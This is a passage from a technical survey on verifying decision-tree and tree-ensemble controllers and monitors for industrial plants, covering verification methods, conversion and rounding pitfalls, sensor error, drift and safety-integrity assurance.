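Chang and colleagues checked the controllers at discrete steps and found that the tree was up to 21 times faster to verify than the network on the mountain-car problem and up to twice as fast on the cart-pole problem. In these tests, the verifier enclosed the reachable states in a box after every step or two. Putting all the steps into one formula worked poorly because the formula must contain a copy of the controller for each step. With a limit of 60,000 seconds (about 17 hours), this approach reached 38 steps for a network with one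 hidden neuron and 64 steps for the equivalent tree with three leaves. It never got past 10 steps on the cart-pole problem.

### Ensembles as controllers

With an ensemble, the verifier must also determine which action has the highest total score across the trees. Two methods do this for plants modelled in discrete time steps, so neither detects violations between steps.

Jain and colleagues use predicate abstraction. A predicate is a condition such as "T > 370", and the verifier groups states that satisfy the same predicates. For each pair of groups, it then checks whether the controller can take the plant from a state in one to a state in the other. If no chain of such steps leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the controller is safe.

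For the coolant controller, the verifier needs only the predicate "T > 370" to prove that no reading ever exceeds 370 °C. The predicate splits readings into an unsafe group, above 370 °C, and a safe group, at or below it. Within the safe group, the controller keeps the valve closed only at 340 °C or below, and the next reading is then at most 370 °C. When it opens the valve, the temperature falls. No step leads from the safe group to the unsafe one, so the verifier doesn't have to trace the six rounds in the table.

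A group may also contain states that the plant never reaches. If the coolant starts between 305 and 308 °C, its readings never exceed 368 °C. With a limit of 369 °C, the predicate "T > 369" would produce a false violation, because a reading of 340 °C, which never occurs from these starting temperatures, leads to 370 °C. The verifier then adds predicates to separate such states from the reachable ones and tries again.

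The Veritas solver checks each pair of groups. It accepts only an interval for each input, so it can't directly use a relationship such as T′ = T + 30, where T′ is the next reading. Jain and colleagues express these relationships as penalty trees, like those that stop a controller from choosing forbidden actions.

In their test problem from Airbus, parts may not arrive in the order the factory needs them. A state is unsafe if every storage rack is full, because in practice one should stay free for parts that arrive off schedule. Training an ensemble to match its neural network was sometimes hard on this problem.

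The verifier proved some ensembles safe within seconds, while the check of the original network timed out after 12 hours. Jain and colleagues also tried nuXmv, a general verifier for systems that change in steps. It was faster on some test problems, including the Airbus one when the controller could choose only among available actions, but it solved none of the robot problems.

Schubert and Höller instead follow the exact set of reachable states, which they store as a binary decision diagram. This is a graph for checking whether a state belongs to the set by testing one bit at a time, and it stores identical parts only once. For instance, a whole-number temperature from 0 to 511 takes nine bits, but the diagram for all temperatures of 256 or more needs only one test, on the first bit. The method requires every variable to be a whole number within limits.

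The search begins with the starting states. In each round, the verifier checks for unsafe states, removes states that have reached the goal, and works out where the controller's actions lead from the rest. It stops when it finds an unsafe state or no new states. Computing the controller's action for every possible state in advance took most of the time, so the best version computes it only for the states reached so far.

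That version settled 27 of 30 test controllers within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, compared with 26 for predicate abstraction. The difference in speed was larger. For an ensemble of 20 eight-level trees that stacks blocks, it took 138 seconds, compared with 3,153 for predicate abstraction. For the largest version of the Airbus problem, it took 1 and 4 seconds for two ensembles, compared with 20 and 26.

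The Airbus results may be less impressive than they look, because five of the six searches ended after a single step. In these tests, the controllers could choose actions that weren't available, which would leave the system stuck. Both methods count a stuck system as safe, since their version of the reach-avoid property requires only that the system never enters an unsafe state before reaching its goal. The system doesn't have to reach the goal, so a robot that turned on the spot forever would pass. Jain and colleagues measured how often most of their controllers reached the goal, but only by simulation.

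### Repairing a controller

When a closed loop is unsafe, the decision that causes a violation may come well before it. With a trip at 360 °C, the coolant controller's mistake is to keep the valve closed at a reading of 335 °C, about eight seconds before the temperature passes 360 °C.

Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, automatically search for decisions after which no controller can still guarantee safety. Their program generates runs that end in failure and finds the step in each run where that guarantee became impossible. It then changes the leaf values as little as possible so that the ensemble chooses a different action at that step. Because other states share those leaves, one change can also correct similar mistakes in those states.

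The program repeats this until it finds no more mistakes, then calls a verifier. On nearly all of the 13 groups of test problems, the repaired controllers were unsafe from substantially fewer starting states and reached the goal at least as often as before. However, the verifier often ran out of time and proved only some of the repaired controllers safe. For the others, the evidence is that the search, which is a form of testing, found no more failures.

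### Heating and cooling a building

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, verified part of a building temperature controller. Their tree chooses temperature settings every 15 minutes based on the room temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people present.

The tree imitates a controller that used a neural network to predict room temperatures and tried random sequences of settings to find a good one. That controller was erratic. In one situation, it had a more than 10% chance each of choosing the lowest heating setting, 15 °C, and the highest, 22 °C. An and colleagues ran it repeatedly for each situation and trained the tree on the setting it chose most often.

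The tree had to meet three criteria. The version trained for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves, and the one for Tucson had 1,646. The winter comfort range was 20 to 23.5 °C.

| Criterion | Method | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the room is too warm, the setting is below the room temperature | Check of the leaves | No leaf changed | No leaf changed |
| If the room is too cold, the setting is above the room temperature | Check of the leaves | No leaf changed | 88 leaves changed |
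| If the room is comfortable, it stays comfortable | Estimate from samples | 94.6% | 95.1% |

The first two criteria are rules on single outputs. They ensure that the controller pushes the temperature in the right direction, but not that the room ever becomes comfortable. When a leaf broke a rule, An and colleagues replaced its setting with the middle of the comfort range.

The published algorithm may also miss some violations. As printed, it checks a leaf only if the leaf's whole box lies outside the comfort range. It would therefore skip a leaf for rooms between 19 and 21 °C, even though some of those rooms are too cold. The accompanying description suggests that the algorithm should check such leaves, so the error may be only in the printed version.

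Only the third criterion concerns the closed loop, and An and colleagues estimated it instead of proving it. They sampled situations similar to past weather and used the neural network to predict the room temperature one step ahead. Their argument that one step is enough for any length of time would hold if no sample failed, because a comfortable room would then always lead to another. But about 5% of samples failed. If failures were independent, a 94.6% chance of staying comfortable at each step would leave only a 64% chance of staying comfortable for two hours (0.946⁸ ≈ 0.64). Real failures probably cluster in difficult weather, so the true figure could be quite different.

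An and colleagues then tested the trees in a detailed simulation of a five-zone building in January. Compared with the building's standard controller, the trees saved 149.6 kWh over the month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson. The best earlier learned controller saved 129.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 32.5 kWh in Tucson. The paper reports that the trees saved 68.4% more energy than that controller, which appears to be the average of the two cities' percentages. Across both cities combined, the trees saved about 37% more. The tree chose each setting in about 0.2 milliseconds, over 1,000 times faster than the earlier learned controllers, so it could run on much cheaper hardware.

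### Starting from a safe controller

A developer can compute a safe controller from a model of the plant instead of training one and then trying to verify it. The computation divides the plant's states into a finite grid and works out which actions are safe in each cell. The resulting table is huge and may not fit in a small industrial computer's memory, so the developer can store the controller as a tree instead.

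*SOS* (2019) describes this approach for Uppaal Stratego, a tool that computes control strategies. In one example, a car must follow another as closely as possible while always keeping a safe distance. The tool first finds every action that is safe whatever the car in front does. It then learns which of these actions keeps the gap smallest. The resulting strategy lists almost 6 million situations, but an equivalent tree has about 2,713 nodes. Accepting a somewhat larger gap reduces the tree to 1,247 nodes, and the strategy is still safe.

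Ordinary tree training would break the guarantee because it gives each leaf the most common answer among its examples. Suppose a leaf covers 10 situations, and accelerating is safe in eight of them. A majority vote would allow the car to accelerate in all 10. The method in *SOS* allows an action only if it is safe in every situation the leaf covers. The resulting tree can be smaller than the original table. It may forbid some safe actions, but it never permits an unsafe one.

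*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that converts such tables into trees and writes them out as C code. In one example, the controller heats a building with 10 rooms and two heaters. The table has 52,488 pairs of states and safe actions, and standard training turned it into a tree with 8,648 comparisons. In most states, however, several actions are safe, and the controller can use any one of them. By choosing the action that is safe in the most states, the tool produced a tree with three comparisons. That tree uses the temperature of only two rooms, so the building needs two sensors instead of 10.

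A small tree also lets engineers see what the controller does. In a cruise-control example, Ashok and colleagues noticed that the controlled car slowed down when the car in front was far away. The conversion to a tree was exact, but the model of the cars contained a mistake. The safety guarantee therefore depends on both an exact conversion and a correct plant model.

A developer can also keep a learned controller and use the table of safe actions as a shield, which blocks any action that isn't in the table. The controller can then be too complex to verify, because the guarantee comes from the shield. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use trees to explain a shield's decisions to the people who work with it. One tree sorts all states into four categories:

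- **Safe:** every action has an acceptable risk.
- **Critical:** only some actions do.
- **Dangerous:** no action does, but nothing has gone wrong yet.
- **Unsafe:** the system has already broken the safety requirement.

For critical and dangerous states, a further tree shows which actions the shield allows. The trees match the shield exactly. In a simulation of a three-lane motorway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The tree of categories had 57 nodes, and the trees for individual situations had 45 on average. The trees' size depends partly on whether the engineer supplies useful quantities for them to test, such as the distance to the nearest car.

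The shield allowed no risk in the motorway tests, but a developer can set the risk limit above zero. The limit applies to each action separately, and the calculation assumes that the controller takes the safest available action at every later step. If the controller instead takes a small permitted risk at every step, its chance of an accident over a long run can be much higher than the limit.

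## Differences between the verified model and the installed system

A proof covers the trees, input ranges and plant equations that an engineer gave the verifier. The installed system can differ from all of these. Its software may round numbers differently, its sensors may be wrong, and its plant may heat up faster than the equations predict.

### Arithmetic and conversion

A program has to convert the trained trees to the verifier's format, and often another converts them to code for the plant's computer. Either program can change the model.

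The base score is easy to get wrong. XGBoost stores it apart from the trees, and Kumar warns that leaving it out shifts every score. According to XGBoost's *Intercept*, the library also saves the base score as a probability when a model has two classes. A saved value of 0.5 means that the software adds 0 to the score.

The coolant monitor has a base score of 0, so XGBoost would save it as 0.5. A converter that added the 0.5 directly would raise the lowest score in R1's region from −0.2 to 0.3. The verifier would then report that R1 is proved, even though the real monitor violates it. R2 and R3 would also pass, so the results would give no sign of the error.

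A library update can cause the same kind of error. Since September 2025, XGBoost has stored a separate base score for each class in multiclass models. According to XGBoost's *3.1.3 Patch Release* (2026), the library's own SHAP code needed a correction for this a month later.

Rounding can greatly change a tree's output because the output jumps at each threshold. ONNX is a common format for moving trained models between programs. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* gives an example, built to fail, in which a converted tree's prediction is off by 191. Using the same number types at every step before the tree reduced the largest error to 0.00002.

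For most sensor readings the risk is small. Near 340 °C, a 32-bit floating-point number is accurate to within 0.00002 °C, which is much more precise than a plant's temperature sensor. Counters are more of a problem, because 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216. A counter of operating seconds would pass that limit after 194 days. In an example from the XGBoost documentation, the date 20180131 becomes 20180132, which can send the input down the wrong branch.

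The remedy is to make the verified model match the installed software exactly. Kumar rounds all thresholds and inputs to 32 bits, as XGBoost does. Rounding the thresholds would be wrong for scikit-learn, because its trees compare 32-bit inputs with 64-bit thresholds, as *Float, double with ONNX* (2019) reports.

The order in which the software adds the trees' outputs also affects the score. Suppose the system raises an alarm when the score is above 0, and four trees output 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.6, which add up to exactly 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding them in that order gives about 0.0000000000000001, which raises the alarm. Adding them in the order 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, −0.6 gives 0, which does not. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out a similar difference in forests, where some software adds the trees' outputs and then divides by the number of trees, while other software divides each output first.

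Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved for neural networks that a verifier can be sound for exact arithmetic but wrong about the installed software, unless it follows the device's precision and order of operations. Tree ensembles allow a simpler remedy, because once the inputs and thresholds match, only the final sum involves rounding. Each 32-bit addition has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For 100 trees with outputs between −1 and 1, the error in the total is therefore at most about

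99 × 100 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0006,

whatever the order. If the verifier proves that every score in a rule's region is above 0.001 instead of 0, the rule also holds on the device.

Small devices often need larger changes. *FQTree* (2026) describes a method that turns boosted trees into circuits and replaces their thresholds and leaf values with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary places. With two binary places, the coolant monitor's leaf values would become multiples of 0.25. The 0.6 in Tree 2 would become 0.5, and the score below 330 °C with flow below 40% would fall from 0.1 to 0. The monitor would then break R2, which the original satisfies. The developer should therefore verify the fixed-point version. Adding its numbers in any order also gives the same sum, as long as they don't overflow.

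*InTreeger* (Bart, Endres Forlin and colleagues, 2025) converts forests into C code that uses only whole numbers. The code multiplies each leaf's probability by 2³²/n, where n is the number of trees, and rounds down. In 10 random splits of the data, the converted forests predicted the same class as the originals for every test sample. These tests don't prove that the two versions always agree, but the rounding error is small enough to bound. Rounding lowers each tree's contribution by less than 1, so it lowers a class's total by less than n, or n/2³² as a probability. For 100 trees, that is about 0.00000002. If the verifier proves that the winning class leads by more than this, the whole-number version will predict the same class.

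Missing readings need separate treatment. During training, XGBoost chooses which branch to follow when a reading is missing, but Kumar's encoding, for example, leaves these branches out. Suppose training chose the higher-flow branch in both coolant trees. If the flow sensor stops sending data while the temperature is 345 °C, the trees output 0.2 and −0.4, and the monitor raises no alarm.

A valid reading can also end up in that branch. Some data formats leave out zeros, and XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its trees treat the omitted values as missing. At 345 °C and 0% flow, the score would then be −0.2 instead of 1.3, so the monitor would miss a complete loss of flow. An engineer can give each reading a yes-or-no variable in the formula to mark whether it is missing, so that the verifier checks both cases. A simpler solution is to raise an alarm whenever a reading is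 missing.

### Checking the conversion

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani check conversions with a method called translation validation. They convert a model F to the verifier's format, convert the result back, and test whether it equals the original:

F = conv⁻¹(conv(F)).

The developers of the verifier VoTE compared it with Silva and found that Silva's files store leaf values as 32-bit integers, which Silva later scales to fractions, while VoTE's files store 64-bit fractions. After they added the scaling step to VoTE, they found no differences in any of the models.

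This method checks the file's contents but not how a program interprets them. A converter that correctly copied the saved base score of 0.5 would pass, even if the verifier then added 0.5 to the score instead of 0.

Running counterexamples on the real model can reveal such errors. Kumar did this for every counterexample, and the scores matched. But a proof provides no input to run, so this check would miss the error in the base-score example, where the verifier would wrongly report R1 as proved.

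The engineer can instead derive test inputs from the trees' leaves and thresholds. One input for each leaf, plus readings at and on either side of each threshold, covers every branch. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each, the leaves require 6,400 inputs if the test program can read each tree's output separately. Running these tests on the plant's computer also checks the compiled code.

Random samples check much less of a model. Kumar compared his encoding of an explainable boosting machine with the original on 20 test samples, and the scores agreed to within 10⁻¹². The model computes each score by adding ten stored values, one per term, so 20 samples check at most 200 of its thousands of values.

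### A verifier error with three or more classes

The verification method can also be wrong. Earlier verifiers for tree ensembles handled models with several classes by comparing two classes at a time. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) proved in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that this approach can give incorrect results.

Suppose a monitor has the classes "healthy", "worn bearing" and "blocked filter", and an engineer wants to know whether it can ever report "healthy" in a dangerous range. The older method checks separately whether "healthy" can beat "worn bearing" and whether it can beat "blocked filter". It may treat two positive results as showing that the monitor can report "healthy", even though they may come from different inputs.

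In an example by Devos and colleagues, a forest gives three classes totals of 15, 6 and 18 for one input, and 16, 20 and 8 for another. The first class beats the second on one input and the third on the other, but no input gives it the highest total.

They compared the older method with a new one on about 136,000 questions of this kind. On six public datasets, the pairwise answers were inconclusive in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for forests. The class could win in some of these cases, but a tool that treated every inconclusive result as "possible" would have been wrong in up to 16% of cases for boosted trees and 21% for forests.

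Whether the error from pairwise comparison affects safety depends on the property being checked. A pairwise proof that the monitor never reports "healthy" is valid, because a class that can't beat one of its rivals anywhere in the range can't win there. For this property, the error would only make the verifier report a violation that doesn't exist. But if the monitor must be able to report "blocked filter" somewhere in the range, the same error would produce a false proof that it can. Ordinary robustness checks avoid the problem because the output changes as soon as any one rival beats the current class.

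Devos and colleagues corrected this by extending Veritas to consider all classes together. For each partial combination of leaves, the search takes the highest score the chosen class can still reach. It then finds the lowest score each rival can still have and subtracts the largest of these. If the result is not above 0, the class can't win in that part of the input range. For boosted trees, the average time per question rose from at most 0.02 seconds to as much as 0.84 seconds, while for forests neither method was always faster.

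A developer can guard against such errors by proving each important rule with two methods. Kumar used two methods to prove that stronger shaking never lowers his constrained model's score. Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds, and comparing two copies of the whole ensemble took 480 seconds. Both proofs used the same encoding of the trees, so a conversion error could affect both.

### Sensor errors

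R1 requires an alarm at 340 °C or more, but the monitor receives only a sensor reading of the temperature. Suppose the developer has made the monitor satisfy R1 by adding the input filter, which raises the alarm for any reading of 340 °C or more. If the coolant is at 342 °C but the sensor reads 337 °C at 70% flow, the filter doesn't act, the trees give a score of −0.2, and the monitor raises no alarm. The proof of R1 is still correct because it covers readings rather than true temperatures.

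If the sensor error is at most e, a true temperature of 340 °C can give a reading as low as 340 − e. To cover this error, the monitor has to raise an alarm at every reading from 340 − e upwards. For errors of up to 5 °C, the verifier must prove the rule from 335 °C upwards, and the filter must also start at 335 °C.

Sensor error also affects R3, which forbids alarms below 330 °C when the flow is 40% or more. At a true temperature just below 330 °C, the reading can be almost 335 °C, so the monitor has to stay silent at all readings below 335 °C in that flow range. Both rules can hold for true temperatures only if

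330 + e ≤ 340 − e,

which means that e can be at most 5 °C. With a less accurate sensor, no monitor that relies on these readings could satisfy both rules, and the plant would need a better sensor or a wider gap between the rules.

If the error keeps growing, it eventually exceeds the margin. A sensor that drifts by 0.5 °C a month uses up a 5 °C margin in 10 months, so technicians have to recalibrate it before then. Tests on old data can miss this problem. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* found in 2025 that standard cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of its original data, overestimates performance because it doesn't properly account for drift.

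Delayed readings have a similar effect. If the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute and readings arrive 90 seconds late, they are 3 °C too low. With a 5 °C sensor error as well, the rule has to start at 332 °C, which leaves no room for R3.

No such margin protects against a stuck sensor, because the true temperature can rise by any amount while the reading stays at 320 °C. The plant then needs a second sensor or a check that detects when a reading has stopped changing. The software should also check for readings outside the range used in the proof. The coolant proofs cover temperatures only up to 400 °C, so a reading of 900 °C should raise an alarm without being passed to the trees.

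Some inputs are calculated from others. Suppose a monitor uses the outlet temperature, the inlet temperature and the difference between them, and each sensor can be off by up to 5 °C. If the outlet sensor reads 5 °C too low, the difference is also 5 °C too low, and if the inlet sensor reads 5 °C too high at the same time, the difference is 10 °C too low. An engineer who allows errors in the two sensors but none in the difference leaves out real cases. Letting all three inputs vary independently, with the difference off by up to 10 °C, covers these cases but adds impossible ones. The most precise approach is to put the equation for the difference in the formula and let only the sensor readings vary.

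The proof should also cover the software that scales or averages readings, because a tiny rounding difference can send an input down another path in the tree. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* describes such a difference, which arises when conversion replaces division by a number with multiplication by its reciprocal.

### Plant equations and timing

A proof about a controller also depends on how the plant behaves. Take the one-tree coolant controller, which opens the valve at readings above 340 °C, with a reading every 2 seconds. The highest temperature the plant can reach is

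340 + e + r·g,

where e is how far the sensor can read too low, r is the heating rate with the valve closed, and g is the longest time from one reading until the valve can respond to the next. The plant trips at 360 °C.

| Situation | e | r | g | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the proof | 0 °C | 3 °C/s | 2 s | 346 °C |
| Sensor reads 5 °C too low | 5 °C | 3 °C/s | 2 s | 351 °C |
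| Plant heats faster | 0 °C | 4 °C/s | 2 s | 348 °C |
| Controller misses one reading | 0 °C | 3 °C/s | 4 s | 352 °C |
| All three together | 5 °C | 4 °C/s | 4 s | 361 °C |

The plant can withstand each of these problems alone but not all three together, so the engineer has to include every tolerance in the same proof. For example, the verifier can treat the heating rate as an extra state that starts anywhere between 3 and 4 °C a second and stays constant. The proof then covers every rate in that range.

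The formula assumes that opening the valve cools the plant. If a worn valve opens only partway and the temperature still rises by 0.5 °C a second, the temperature will eventually exceed any limit, however quickly the controller reacts. The proof must therefore assume a minimum cooling rate, and maintenance staff need to test that the valve still provides it.

Slow software lengthens g. Bart and colleagues ran a forest of 30 five-level trees on a 16 MHz microcontroller and report 0.6 seconds per prediction. In that time, a temperature changing at 3 °C a second would change by another 1.8 °C. The real time is probably much shorter, because 0.6 seconds is enough for 7.2 million instructions and each prediction needs at most 150 comparisons and 210 additions. The reported figure may be the total for the 10,000 predictions in the test. A developer should measure the longest running time on the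 actual device, including delays caused by other programs.

### Checking the assumptions during operation

Separate software can check many of these assumptions while the plant runs.

| Assumption | Check during operation |
|---|---|
| Readings stay within the proved range | Compare each reading with the limits |
| No sensor is stuck | Look for readings that stay exactly the same for unusually long |
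| Each temperature sensor is accurate to 5 °C | Compare two sensors, which should differ by at most 10 °C |
| The controller responds on time | Measure the time since its last output |
| The plant heats by at most 3 °C a second | Compare the rise between readings with the plant equations |

If a check fails, the proof no longer applies, and the fallback has to take over while it can still keep the plant safe. For example, a separate timer could open the coolant valve after 2.5 seconds without an output. At 3 °C a second, the temperature would rise 7.5 °C before the valve opened.

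Some failures are hard to detect this way. Two sensors of the same type may drift together and still agree. If each reading can be off by 5 °C in either direction, the difference between two readings can be off by 10 °C. Over 2 seconds, sensor error could hide a heating rate of up to 8 °C a second. Measuring over a longer period reduces this uncertainty but delays the response. These checks therefore can't replace regular calibration and maintenance.

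### Verifying again after changes

Plant equipment changes as it ages, which the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists as an example of drift. Drift often makes predictive models less accurate. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) attributes the failure of industrial models to changing process conditions and equipment changeovers. Its case study uses a neural network, though, and there is little direct evidence of how quickly tree models in working plants go out of date.

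Drift doesn't invalidate a proof about the trees alone. If the plant starts to run hotter, R1 still holds for every reading in the proved range, whereas an accuracy figure from last year's data may no longer apply. But drift can make the rule unsuitable, for example if a worn part now fails at 335 °C. It can also invalidate plant equations or relationships between sensors that a proof may assume.

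Developers often respond to drift by retraining the model, which produces new trees that need a new proof. For soft sensors, programs that estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly, *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining daily or weekly when a process drifts slowly, or retraining when errors stay above a limit for several periods in a row. A tree model retrained weekly would need to be verified 52 times a year.

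This is practical for a small model. Kumar's slowest reported check, on an explainable boosting machine, took 1,331 seconds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani needed nearly four hours for one digit-recognition ensemble, which would be harder to fit into a daily schedule.

Even retraining on the same data requires a new proof, because XGBoost's results can differ slightly between runs. The developer should record which model file, library version and converter the proof covers, and repeat the verification when any of them changes. A new sensor or a different time between readings can also require a new proof. Until the retrained model passes, the plant can keep using the old one if its assumptions still hold and it is accurate enough.

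## Why a proved property may not meet an operating requirement

Suppose the trees, the inputs and the plant are exactly as the verifier assumed. Suppose also that the developer has added the input filter to the coolant monitor, so that it satisfies R1, R2 and R3. The plant's owner may still not have what they need, which is this:

*The monitor must warn the operator in time to prevent overheating, without raising so many false alarms that the operator ignores it.*

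ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on checking AI systems, separates verification from validation. Verification is checking a system against its specification, and validation is checking whether it meets the needs of the people and organisations that use it. The proofs of R1 to R3 are verification, but showing that the system meets the owner's requirement takes validation.

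### What each part of the requirement needs

| Part of the requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alarm at every reading of 340 °C or more (R1) | Proof |
| The coolant takes at least ten minutes to rise from 340 °C to the trip at 360 °C | Plant equations and measured heating rates |
| The monitor rarely misses a fault that no rule covers | Statistics from recorded faults |
| The monitor rarely raises an alarm when nothing is wrong | Statistics from normal operation |
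| The operator notices the alarm, believes it and knows what to do | Drills, interviews and records of past alarms |
| The operator can cool the plant in the time left | Timed drills with the usual number of staff |

A verifier for tree models can check only the first row. Whether the response comes "in time" depends on three other rows. Suppose the alarm sounds ten minutes before the plant would trip, but the operator needs three minutes to confirm it and four to reach a manual valve, and the cold water needs another five to take effect. The response then takes 12 minutes, and the plant trips even though the monitor satisfied R1.

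### False alarms as part of the requirement

Faults are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a plant overheats once every five years, and its monitor catches every case but also raises one false alarm a month. In five years the operator hears 60 false alarms and one real alarm, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real.

Accuracy figures can hide this problem. A monitor that takes a reading every 10 seconds takes about 260,000 a month. If it is right for 99.9% of healthy readings, it is wrong about 260 times a month. Those errors could form one long false alarm or 260 short ones, which would affect the operator very differently.

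Rules can also cause false alarms. R2 requires an alarm whenever the flow is below 40%. Suppose the plant runs at 35% flow for an hour during each weekly start-up, after the coolant has reached 250 °C. A monitor proved to satisfy R2 will then raise a false alarm every week. The developer could add the operating mode as an input and suspend R2 during start-up, but the monitor would no longer have to report a pump that fails at that time.

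R3 instead forbids alarms below 330 °C when the flow is 40% or more. If plant records show that 99.9% of healthy readings fall in that region, a proof of R3 limits false alarms to 0.1% of healthy readings. That is still up to 260 readings a month, so the owner would also need to know how many of them trigger alarms.

No calculation on the trees can show how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which adopts the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can even add to it. In its example, a driver takes over from an automated car that is going slowly because of black ice the driver hasn't noticed. A plant operator could similarly silence a correct alarm because the gauges look normal.

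### What the rules leave out

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani explain that range and robustness checks are generally not enough for safety because safety engineers usually set richer requirements. In their later study, they call the ten aircraft collision-avoidance rules "mere sanity checks" that do not make a complete safety argument.

The difficulty arises partly because training data take the place of a specification. According to TR 5469, this means engineers have no individual statements to trace a model's behaviour to. The report gives the example of a car that has to detect every pedestrian, where engineers can't easily define all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. It is similarly hard to define all the cases of a worn bearing.

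Requirements often contain errors even in systems without machine learning. *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) reports that most errors in critical systems arise in the requirements. It also reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, does not require engineers to check requirements for consistency or completeness, and proposes adding both checks.

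A program could do part of this work for the coolant monitor. It would find no conflict between R1, R2 and R3, and only one gap, at temperatures from 330 °C to just below 340 °C with flow of 40% or more. That gap covers 4% of the input range, so the rules look almost complete.

The rules are complete only for the two quantities the monitor reads. Suppose a blockage creates a hot spot far from the temperature sensor, while the sensor reads 320 °C and the flow is 70%. R3 then requires the monitor to raise no alarm while the plant is being damaged. The rule is reasonable for those readings, but the monitor lacks an input that would reveal the fault. A verifier can't detect this gap because neither the trees nor the rules include the missing quantity.

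A one-line program that raises an alarm at 340 °C or more, or at a flow below 40%, satisfies all three rules without any trees. The trees can improve on that program only in the 4% of the range where no rule applies, and the proofs give no assurance there. In a real monitor with dozens of inputs, the rules would usually leave a much larger part of the range uncovered.

### From a hazard to a proof

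Partial properties are still useful, because a proof can rule out a hazard that engineers already know about. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani propose using such proofs in safety arguments, provided that engineers can trace the safety requirements to properties of the model's inputs and outputs. A safety argument, or assurance case, sets out why a system is acceptably safe and gives evidence for each step. For the coolant monitor, it could look like this:

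1. **Hazard.** The coolant can overheat and damage the plant.
2. **Requirement.** The operator must have at least ten minutes to act before the coolant reaches 360 °C.
3. **Property.** The coolant heats by at most 2 °C a minute, so an alarm at 340 °C gives ten minutes. The monitor must therefore satisfy R1.
4. **Proof.** The verifier proves R1, and further tests confirm that the installed software matches the verified model.
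5. **Response.** Timed drills show that operators can cool the plant within ten minutes.

The third step, where engineers turn the requirement into a property, is the weakest because it depends on them having thought of every way the coolant can heat up. If a blocked pipe made the coolant heat up by 5 °C a minute, the same alarm would give only four minutes' warning. R1 would still be true, and the verifier would still prove it. The fifth step is also uncertain, but staff can practise it in repeated drills, which they can't do for a fault nobody has thought of.

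The proof in step 4 still removes a real danger. Without the filter, the monitor raised no alarm at 345 °C and 80% flow. Once R1 is proved, further work on the verifier adds little, and the owner would gain more from studying how quickly the plant can heat up.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), a specification for the use of mathematical proof in safety software, has a useful term here. An "assurance point" consists of two items, such as a specification and a program, and a property of the pair that someone could formally prove. The monitor has at least two:

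- R1 and the trees, with the property that the trees satisfy R1.
- The trees and the compiled code, with the property that both always give the same answer.

The owner's requirement and R1 do not form an assurance point, because the requirement is written in ordinary language and includes an operator's behaviour. IEC also notes that a proof may be possible in principle but too complex to write out in full and check reliably. An assessor who receives a proof about a large ensemble may therefore have to evaluate the verifier instead of reading the proof.

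### Why a proof is not a failure probability

A proof of R1 covers every reading of 340 °C or more, but it does not show how often such readings occur. The probability that the monitor misses a dangerous event depends on that frequency as well as on whether R1 holds.

Let A be the set of overheating events in which the temperature reaches 340 °C at least ten minutes before the damage. R1 guarantees a timely alarm for every event in A, so the monitor can fail only in the others:

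P(miss) = P(not A) × P(miss, given not A) ≤ P(not A).

Two plants could install the same monitor with the same proof and miss very different shares of their overheating events. If 99% of the events at the first plant are slow enough to belong to A, the monitor misses at most 1% of all events there. If half the events at the second plant come from sudden blockages, which are too fast to belong to A, the proof guarantees only that the monitor misses at most 50%.

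The inequality turns a proof into a limit on the failure rate, but to use it, engineers must estimate P(not A) from recorded events. If 300 independent overheating events all belong to A, the rule used earlier for tests without a failure gives 95% confidence that P(not A) is at most 1%. Testing the monitor directly on 300 such events without a failure would give the same limit on its failure rate, so the proof does not reduce the number of events needed. At one event every five years, a single plant would take 1,500 years to produce them, so the owner would have to rely on records from many similar plants.

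With the proof, those records remain valid after the developer retrains the model and proves R1 again, because they describe only how the plant heats up. Records used for training can also serve as evidence, whereas a direct test needs new ones. This works only if the engineers chose the 340 °C limit without looking at the same records. Otherwise they may have picked a limit that fits those records by chance.

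### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) to specify how reliable a safety function must be. A safety function brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there, for example by opening an emergency valve. For low-demand functions, which the plant needs at most once a year, the standard measures reliability by the average probability that the function fails when needed. The table gives the ranges published by the instrument maker PR electronics and restates the upper limits as failures per demand, the form used by the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs.

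| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 1 failure in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

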